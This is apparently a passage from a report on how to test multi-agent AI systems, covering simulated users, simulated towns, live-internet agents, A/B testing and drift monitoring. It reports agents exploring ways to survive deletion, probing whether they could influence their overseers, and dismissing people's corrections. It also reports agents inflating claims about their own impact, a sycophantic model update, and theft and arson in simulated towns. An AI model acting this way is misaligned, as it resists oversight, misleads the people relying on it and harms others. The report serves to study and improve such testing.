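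GPT-4o wrote the least like a person, but its success rates were almost as close to people's as those of a second group of people. GPT-5.1 reacted to errors the most like a person, but its success rates were the furthest from people's. So a developer may need one simulator to measure how often an agent succeeds and another to learn how customers respond to its mistakes. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better simulators.

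### Errors that cancel out

The last column averages the size of the errors without letting them cancel. If tasks fall into groups by difficulty, and w is each group's share of the tasks, the measure is

Σ w × |success with simulated users − success with people|

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent never completed with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed. The agent's success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design. With human participants in the United States it was 45.2%, which looks fairly close.

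But the average error across the six levels was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the hardest tasks, which it had never completed in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The first gap is probably exaggerated, because the researchers judged difficulty from just five runs per task, and a task that the agent completes 20% of the time will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

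The errors also depended on who the customer was. The simulated customers' average error was 20.3 points for Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English and 11.7 points for white participants who spoke Standard American English. The agent succeeded with 39.4% of these Black participants and 50.6% of these white participants, and the gap was 19 points among those aged 55 and over. A developer who relied on the simulated customers would not have seen this disparity. Differences between participants from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller and not statistically significant.

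Simulation can also lead developers to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, but only 40.0% of those with simulators. Developers who saw only the simulated conversations might conclude that the agent needs to be more careful with its tools, when the real ones suggest it needs help coping with vague or mistaken requests.

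No simple correction will fix these results. The simulated patients in the medical trial also did better than real people, but simulated customers made the hardest retail tasks look harder than they were. Across all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits improved, but its average error in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points on the 50 tasks they tested.

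Simulated users also rate agents more generously than people do. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on human-likeness, and higher on willingness to use it again. People also judged 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures to be successes. Some of these disagreements may be faults in the benchmark, which accepts only one final state of the database. Others may be mistakes that the customer couldn't see, as when an employee is satisfied with 40 good laptops and doesn't know that the company overpaid for them.

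The "real users" in both studies are a better comparison than another language model, but they were volunteers playing customers, with no flight to catch and no money at stake.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

Simulating a group raises the same problem on a larger scale, because every member and the world around them may be unrealistic. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five towns and left them to govern themselves for 15 days. Each town had more than 40 locations, and the agents had three kinds of memory and over 120 tools. In four towns, one model ran all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture of models.

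The agents had rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. These appeared in the town's constitution, in each agent's instructions and in the descriptions of the tools. But the agents also had tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings down, and could use them despite the rules. They needed to earn energy to stay alive, and a vote of 70% could remove one of them. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own post about the experiment, gives these results:

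| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within 7 days |

The differences are striking, but each row comes from a single run. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up "several times", without saying how many, and report that the figures varied but the overall pattern did not. If "several" means three, a pattern seen in all three runs could still occur in only about 37% of runs.

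The totals also need adjusting for how long each town lasted. Grok's town had far fewer crimes in total than Gemini's, but both had about 46 a day. In the mixed town, crime rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the agents may have developed some restraint. Emergence AI mentions the simpler possibility that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

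The researchers also argue that how a town ends up may be predictable from its early days, because the towns had diverged within the first week. But for two of the five towns, the first week was the entire run. A fair test would use the first two days to forecast how towns end up before anyone has seen the outcome.

Agents running Claude committed crimes in the mixed town but not in the town where every agent ran Claude, and this is the finding most relevant to test boundaries. The company concludes that safety is a property of the whole group of agents rather than of a single model. The Claude agents may have copied their neighbours, retaliated against them, or run short of resources, and one run of the mixed town isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Running it several times each with one, five and nine Claude agents would at least show whether their behaviour depends on the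 make-up of the group.

Emergence AI, where all six authors work, also has a commercial interest in the subject. Fortune (2026) describes it as an enterprise AI startup, and Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, says it helps small businesses build AI applications. The company's post ends by arguing that future systems need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning limits with a mathematical proof that an agent can't break them. None of the five towns had such limits, so the experiment provides no evidence that they work. To its credit, the company says it is not making causal claims about the models, and it has released its instructions, logs and settings so that others can check its work.

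In a follow-up experiment in September 2026, the researchers ran seven worlds for 16 days and staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Barkley reported through Bloomberg that agents accepted false information without checking it, voted to "kill" another agent, and explored ways to survive deletion when they believed that people might end the experiment. The report gives no rates or numbers of runs. Agents in the first experiment behaved badly without shocks, so the researchers would need matching worlds without shocks to show that the shocks caused this behaviour.

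### Agents on the live internet

The AI Village, run by a research initiative called AI Digest, gives its agents email, a group chat and their own computers connected to the real internet. It began with four agents working two hours a day. More than a year later it had 27, built on models from several companies and working eight hours a day on goals such as raising money for charity. Christine Kozobarich, who observed the project from outside, calls it "closer to a field site" than a controlled experiment. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes several failures that took days or weeks to develop.

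In one case, the agents built a website for checking who qualified for welfare benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International, a large charity, sent a polite refusal that was probably automated. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their tool was useful and repeated this claim in later messages. By the end, they were telling other people that Heifer's staff used the tool to check the eligibility of over 100 million people.

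The agents' memory makes this kind of error more likely. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its notes, and it summarises them when they grow too long. In the process, it tends to lose the doubts attached to its conclusions. An agent can therefore come to treat its own earlier guess as a fact, even without a handoff to another agent.

A simulated charity might never have triggered this, because if it were as obliging as the simulated customers in τ-bench, it might have accepted the offer. But in a sealed simulation, nobody outside would have received false claims. The Village is realistic partly because it involves people who, like the maintainer in AISI's hacking exercise, didn't ask to take part.

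The agents also resisted correction. They once spent a day looking for a document they had imagined, and when people told them it didn't exist, they decided the people were misleading them. The purchasing company would want to know whether its agents might treat an approver the same way. The Village shows that agents can react like this, but not how often they do, because it has no comparison group and Kozobarich describes the most telling incidents.

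A simulated society can be better than a real one for finding causes. Kozobarich summarises TerraLingua, a simulated world in which researchers encouraged some groups of agents to be more creative. Those groups produced more at first, but they neglected basic needs such as gathering resources and their societies became less stable. Emergence AI claims a similar conflict between creativity and stability because Gemini's town was both the most inventive and the most violent. TerraLingua is better evidence of this conflict because its researchers changed the agents' instructions rather than the model.

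Judging by the system cards Anderson looked at, developers' own tests of groups are still narrow. A contest between businesses, such as Vending-Bench Arena, can reveal price-fixing or dishonest dealing, but it isn't designed to show whether an error gets through a handoff between colleagues or whether a tired approver would stop it.

### What makes a simulation realistic

A simulation first needs the right mix of agents. A simulated town of copies of one model will exaggerate correlated failures and won't show what happens when different models interact. The purchasing company controls its own three agents but not its suppliers' agents, so its simulated suppliers should run on several models.

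The agents also need to start with notes from earlier work. Every agent in Emergence World started with an empty memory, while those in the Village had months of notes, some of them wrong. The company could start its tests from copies of its agents' real notes, with personal details removed. It should then run the tests long enough for the agents to summarise those notes several times, because doubts get lost in summarising. The number of summaries and handoffs is a better measure of a test's length than the number of days.

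A small group of agents may never show behavior that appears in a large one. OpenAI's test involved tens of thousands of runs, and the message board grew from one stuck agent's request for help. Ten agents might have run for weeks without any of them leaving such a message where another would find it.

Real stakes are the hardest part of real life to simulate. One agent in Emergence World tested whether its public posts could influence the people running the simulation, so it evidently knew it was being watched. An agent that thinks its town is a game may treat arson as a legitimate move. People have a milder form of the same problem, because a volunteer who approves spending in a test won't have to explain an overspend to the finance director. Testers can't make the stakes fully real, but they can compare records from the simulation with records from real work to see where they differ.

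More realism makes results harder to repeat, so it isn't always better. Emergence World gives its agents live news and limited internet access, and Akkil and colleagues admit that this makes it harder to trace behaviour to a cause. Testers can switch the feeds off, so they could explore with them on and then try to reproduce any interesting behaviour without them.

### Checking a simulation before relying on it

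The most convincing check is whether the simulation reproduces a known result. Before using simulated approvers, the company could give them the batch of 500 orders that its real approver judged, including the 20 planted errors. The simulated approvers should match the real one's overall catch rate of 60% and also miss the same kinds of error, because the retail tasks showed that matching the overall rate isn't enough. If a simulated approver catches every arithmetic mistake and the real one catches few, it will be a poor guide to the effect of any change in the screen's design.

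If the company adjusts the simulator to fit those 500 orders, it should use different orders to check whether the simulator is accurate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend improving a simulator with one set of human conversations and checking it with another.

Researchers could test a simulated market by checking whether it reproduces the finding that German petrol stations' margins in small markets rose only when every station had adopted pricing software. But that study may have been in the language model's training data. An unpublished result, or one from after the model's training ended, would be a stricter test.

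Even a simulation that passes will contain assumptions nobody has checked, so testers should vary them. They can change the model that plays the user, make the user ruder or less informative, and alter how quickly agents run out of energy. A conclusion that holds across these changes is more credible than one that depends on a particular simulator. It still isn't proven, because language models share habits such as excessive politeness that may make every version wrong in the same way.

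Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that developers compare many agents using simulated users, then repeat a smaller set of tasks with real people as the users, including easy and hard tasks from each area. If both tests rank the agents in the same order, the developer can trust the larger comparison more.

### Predicting the pattern without the details

Defenders of large simulations say the simulations don't need to get every detail right. Epidemiologists can forecast that a disease will spread without knowing who will catch it. Similarly, a simulation might show that errors will multiply in one arrangement of agents and die out in another, even if it can't predict which agent will make the first mistake. Emergence World offers some support, since each town's character reportedly stayed the same from run to run while the number of crimes varied.

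Simulation works well when the system is far from a tipping point. Suppose each worker passes its output to two others, and simulated workers let 10% of errors through while real ones let 20% through. Each error then leads, on average, to 0.2 errors at the next step in the simulation and 0.4 in reality, so errors soon disappear in both.

Suppose simulated workers let 45% of errors through and real ones let 55% through. The multiplier is 0.9 in the simulation and 1.1 in reality. After ten steps, errors have fallen to about a third of their original number in the simulation but grown to 2.6 times that number in reality. The simulation gets the direction wrong because its rate is off by ten percentage points, about as much as the better simulators were off on τ-bench.

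Emergence AI believes that such tipping points are common and that groups of agents either coordinate fully or collapse. Its own towns don't quite fit this, because Gemini's agents all survived amid constant crime and three agents in the mixed town were still alive at the end. But if tipping points are common, broad patterns will often be the hardest thing to simulate correctly. Testers can check whether they are near a tipping point by raising and lowering each uncertain figure by ten or fifteen points. If the outcome flips, that figure has to come from real people.

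## What has to be tested in real use, and how long does the result hold?

Volunteers can supply some of the figures a simulation lacks, but others exist only where the system is used. If the purchasing company's suppliers start answering enquiries with their own agents, the company can't copy those agents into a simulation, because it doesn't know their instructions or even which models they run on. In a field test, real users work with the system in the setting where they will use it, so the suppliers' agents take part whether or not the company knows about them.

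People also change how they use a system once they know it. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews later learned to hit moving vehicles with it. Similarly, employees at the purchasing company might find that their requests go through faster when they mark everything as urgent.

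Rare events are a problem even for field tests. If a failure occurs in a share p of orders, the chance of seeing it at least once in n orders is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one order in 10,000, a company needs to observe about 30,000 orders. At 500 orders a month, that would take five years. Companies could learn about such failures sooner by sharing them, but they rarely do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Australian government commissioned and published, notes that incident databases mostly record harms that are already public. The subtler failures that companies catch internally don't appear in them.

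### Field testing in stages

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which tests each application in three ways. In model testing, evaluators check whether the application does what its makers claim. In red-teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, evaluators study what happens when people use it in the ordinary way.

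One of the pilot's tasks was to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot. The three tests can produce different results on this task. An application might keep the ending secret when asked scripted questions but reveal it to a determined attacker, or to a viewer who innocently asks whether a character is worth getting attached to. The application needs stronger defences if the attacker succeeds, but it is failing at its normal job if it spoils the ending for an ordinary viewer. The other tasks were planning meals and recommending travel routes and sights. All three are low-stakes tasks for individuals, so the pilot is a better trial of the method than of how an office full of people and agents would behave.

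The purchasing company could start its own field test by letting the agents prepare real orders while the clerk still places them. It could then let the agents buy small items, with a daily spending cap, before allowing orders for 40 laptops. This limits the damage the agents can do, but the early stages can't show how suppliers or approvers react to large orders.

### When the two halves of a test compete

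Companies often run A/B tests, in which a random half of the users get a new version and the rest keep the old one. The comparison is fair only if one user's version doesn't affect another user's results. Purchasing agents that compete for the same stock break this condition.

Suppose a software firm sells the purchasing assistant to 100 companies that all use one supplier. Each company places one order a day, and the supplier takes €1,000 off the first 50 orders. With the old version, every company has an even chance of a discount. The firm then gives 50 companies a version that orders faster, and they get 40 of the 50 discounts:

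| Companies with the new version | Average saving with the new version | Average saving with the old version |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | €500 |
| Half | €800 | €200 |
| All | €500 | – |

The A/B test shows a gain of €600 per order. But once every company has the new version, the average saving returns to €500, because the fast companies had only taken discounts from the slow ones.

The supplier may also react. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical market in which many buyers' agents respond at once to a small price cut. The seller raises its price to deal with the rush, the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, and the same thing happens there. If the supplier in the example responds to the daily rush by halving its discount, the average saving falls to €250 when everyone has the new version. The firm wants to know

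Y(all new) − Y(all old) = 250 − 500 = −€250

where Y is the average saving, but its A/B test measured 800 − 200 = €600. The €600 does roughly answer a different question, which is how much one company gains by switching when half of its rivals already have.

The firm can get the right answer by randomising whole markets. Suppose it sells in 20 regions, each with 100 buyers and its own supplier. It gives the new version to every buyer in ten regions chosen at random, waits for the suppliers to react, and compares the regional averages. The 2,000 buyers then supply only 20 independent results. If the averages vary between regions with a standard deviation of €200, the standard error of the difference is

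200 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ €89

and an estimate of −€250 has a 95% confidence interval from about −€440 to −€60. That is imprecise, but at least it has the right sign.

Randomising markets works less well if buyers can order from the region next door. If there is only one market, the firm can switch the whole market between versions from week to week, in random order. However, agents with a memory may carry over behaviour from one week to the next. With enough regions, the firm could give the new version to a tenth of the buyers in some regions, half in others and all in the rest. This would help to catch effects that appear only once everybody has the new version, as happened at the German petrol stations.

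Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error on the rental site Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*. They tested a fee change twice, once by randomising individual listings and once by randomising groups of similar listings. They attribute about a fifth of the effect measured by randomising individual listings to listings affecting one another. The groups still overlapped somewhat, so the true share may be higher.

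### An update that users liked

An A/B test can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them even when this meant endorsing their anger or an impulsive decision. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it had got through testing.

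The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their doubts, and it released the update based on the other results.

The users' approval was a poor guide because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and believes this weakened another signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up shows that somebody liked a reply, but it can't show whether the advice turned out well a month later. The purchasing company would make the same mistake if it judged its assistant by the approver's satisfaction, since an approver may well prefer summaries that never mention a problem.

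OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some versions before release. It also said it would treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. This is the company's own account, and it published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the other changes in the update.

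### How a test result goes out of date

OpenAI knew that it had changed the model. But according to Richard and colleagues, an agent with a memory can change without anyone declaring a change, and testers usually assume that a result holds until someone does. In their example, a military system keeps track of ships and passes its record from one officer's watch to the next. The record mixes the system's own inferences with observations, and the new officer can't tell them apart. The software version hasn't changed, so no rule requires a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the old test results valid, but then the system couldn't do its job.

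The Department of Defense warns that test results for a system that learns in use are only a "snapshot". Its guidebook gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change would be hard to notice until the vehicle had to cross brown ground. A system that learns mostly from common situations may also lose its training for rare ones, so its average results could improve while it gets worse at handling emergencies.

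The surroundings change too. A supplier may redesign its website, or the company that provides the model may replace it. Some systems can add agents while they are running. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, several countries link their planning systems, and a new country joins with its own rules and chain of command. Once it joins, the list of parts that testers certified and the record of who is responsible for what are both out of date.

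### Keeping the evidence current

The whole team needs new approval when a company changes who reports to whom, even if the agents stay the same, just as it does when one agent is replaced. To keep the cost of re-approval down, Richard and colleagues suggest sorting changes by which evidence they affect, and agreeing in advance on a limited range of changes that need no new approval, as the US regulator allows for medical devices. For example, the purchasing company might let its staff add a supplier's address without new approval but require a full test before the payment agent can read the search agent's notes.

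To detect changes that nobody declares, Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the system as approved, including its memory. Testers regularly give the copy a sample of real requests and compare its decisions with those of the working system. Suppose the company does this with 200 orders and the decisions differ on 30. Some of that is ordinary variation, so the company also runs the frozen copy twice on the same orders and finds that its decisions differ on 12. The gap between 15% and 6% is unlikely to be due to chance, so something has probably changed.

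Somebody has to read the cases to tell whether the change is bad, because in the comparison a sensible adjustment can look exactly like a misunderstanding of what the company wants. The working system may, for example, have learned that one supplier always delivers late. Testers can also remove entries from a copy of the memory and see which removal makes the difference disappear. If an entry is wrong, deleting it may not be enough, because other agents may have copied or summarised it. A frozen copy may also become unavailable if another company owns the model and retires it.

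Between these comparisons, the company can monitor the system and raise an alarm when its behaviour crosses a limit. Some monitoring tools continually update the baseline they use for normal behaviour. This helps them detect sudden changes, but Richard and colleagues warn that slow changes can become part of the baseline. Suppose the share of bad orders starts at 2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. An alarm set at one percentage point above the average of the previous three months would never sound, even though the rate would reach 6.8% after two years. A fixed limit of 3% would catch the rise in about the sixth month.

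Nobody has validated such limits for systems of agents. Richard and colleagues say a main unsolved problem is how much change should trigger a new test, a return to an earlier version or a shutdown, and many of the methods they review have appeared only in preprints. The 3% limit in the example is also arbitrary. At 500 orders a month, a system with a steady 2% rate of bad orders would exceed it by chance about once every 20 months. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but let more bad orders through before the alarm went off. The company could at least base its choice on what an overspend and a retest each cost, and test the alarm on records with an artificial rise in bad orders.

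Evidence about the approver also goes out of date. Reid and colleagues recommend planting errors in the real approval queue too, and comparing what reviewers catch under normal pressure with what they catch when they have plenty of time. They also suggest a maximum workload per reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company would have to slow the agents down or bring in more reviewers.

### When nobody can assemble the whole system

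All these methods assume that one organisation controls the system. Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents into three tiers by the rules the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations share a set of rules, as sellers do on an online marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. A company can move out of the first tier without noticing. If a supplier's salesperson starts using an agent to answer emails, the purchasing system now includes an agent that the company neither chose nor tested.

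One of the report's examples shows what a test inside one company can miss. A buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The negotiation takes several days, and in that time the buyer notices a mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A quick test with a fixed limit would miss this error. Inside one company, somebody could cancel the order, but here the seller may already have shipped the goods. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents check their authority again before committing, and that marketplaces allow a cooling-off period.

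Finding the cause of a failure is also harder when several organisations are involved, because each holds only part of the record, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did after the July break-in. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations give agents verifiable identities and keep logs that can be combined, with each organisation signing its own part. A signature stops an organisation from later denying that it submitted a log, but it doesn't prove that the log is true.

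A company would miss some failures even with perfect records of its own agents. If a thousand companies' agents switch supplier in the same minute, each company sees a sensible purchase, and only the marketplace operator can see that they all switched at once. The operator is therefore best placed to watch for such patterns and to pause trading when they appear. It could also hold rehearsals in which each member connects its real agent and trades with dummy money. These rehearsals would cover only the current members, who might behave better than usual while others are watching.

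Nobody can organise this on the open internet, where it may not be clear how many parties are involved. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, the social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people, or about 88 agents per person. A tester who treated those agents as independent would badly overestimate how much evidence they provided. The agents a company encounters may also hide what they can do, and tests designed for today's conditions become outdated as agents change their surroundings. Companies can still treat every message from outside as untrusted and limit what their own agents may do in response.

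The report proposes a framework based on published research and conversations with industry, but doesn't test it on a working marketplace. Several of its remedies depend on identity systems and shared monitoring that don't exist yet for open environments.

### What official guidance asks for

The three sets of guidance below apply to different things, and none was written for a company in the purchasing company's position:

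| | US defence guidebook | Singapore AISI | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Military systems that act physically without constant human control | Applications built on AI models | The most powerful general-purpose models |
| Main audience | Government testers | In-house and outside evaluators | Model developers |
| After release | Logging, user feedback, regular realistic tests and red-teaming | Monitoring, with planned reassessments and triggers for action | Monitoring, incident reports and updated risk reports |
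| Legal force | Guidance | Advice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |

The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the most extensive guidance on testing AI with people and other systems. It calls for testers to measure how well people and machines share information and hand over control, including when the people are tired or under stress, and to check that separately developed systems can work together. It excludes business software and decision aids that don't act physically, so it wouldn't cover the purchasing assistant. It also reprints binding rules for autonomous weapons, which require the military service that owns a weapon to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

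The advice in Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) fits the purchasing company best. Singapore AISI recommends that evaluators access the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and accumulated memory, while keeping the test isolated from live services. They should also rerun the same set of tests after each change. For pass marks, it suggests naming some failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and otherwise comparing the system with its previous version, with people doing the same job, or with similar systems. The advice barely covers systems that several organisations share.

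The EU published its code of practice in July 2025, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply the following month. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter promise to evaluate their most powerful models before release and to give outside evaluators access afterwards. They also have to update their risk report if something undermines its conclusions, such as a model gaining new tools, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. These promises bind the model's developer but not other companies that build systems with it, for example by connecting several copies to a bank account.

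The six-month interval is a fixed period and isn't based on any measured change in behaviour. The purchasing company could copy the idea by giving each approval an end date and naming the person who has to renew it. If nobody renews it, the agents lose their authority to pay.
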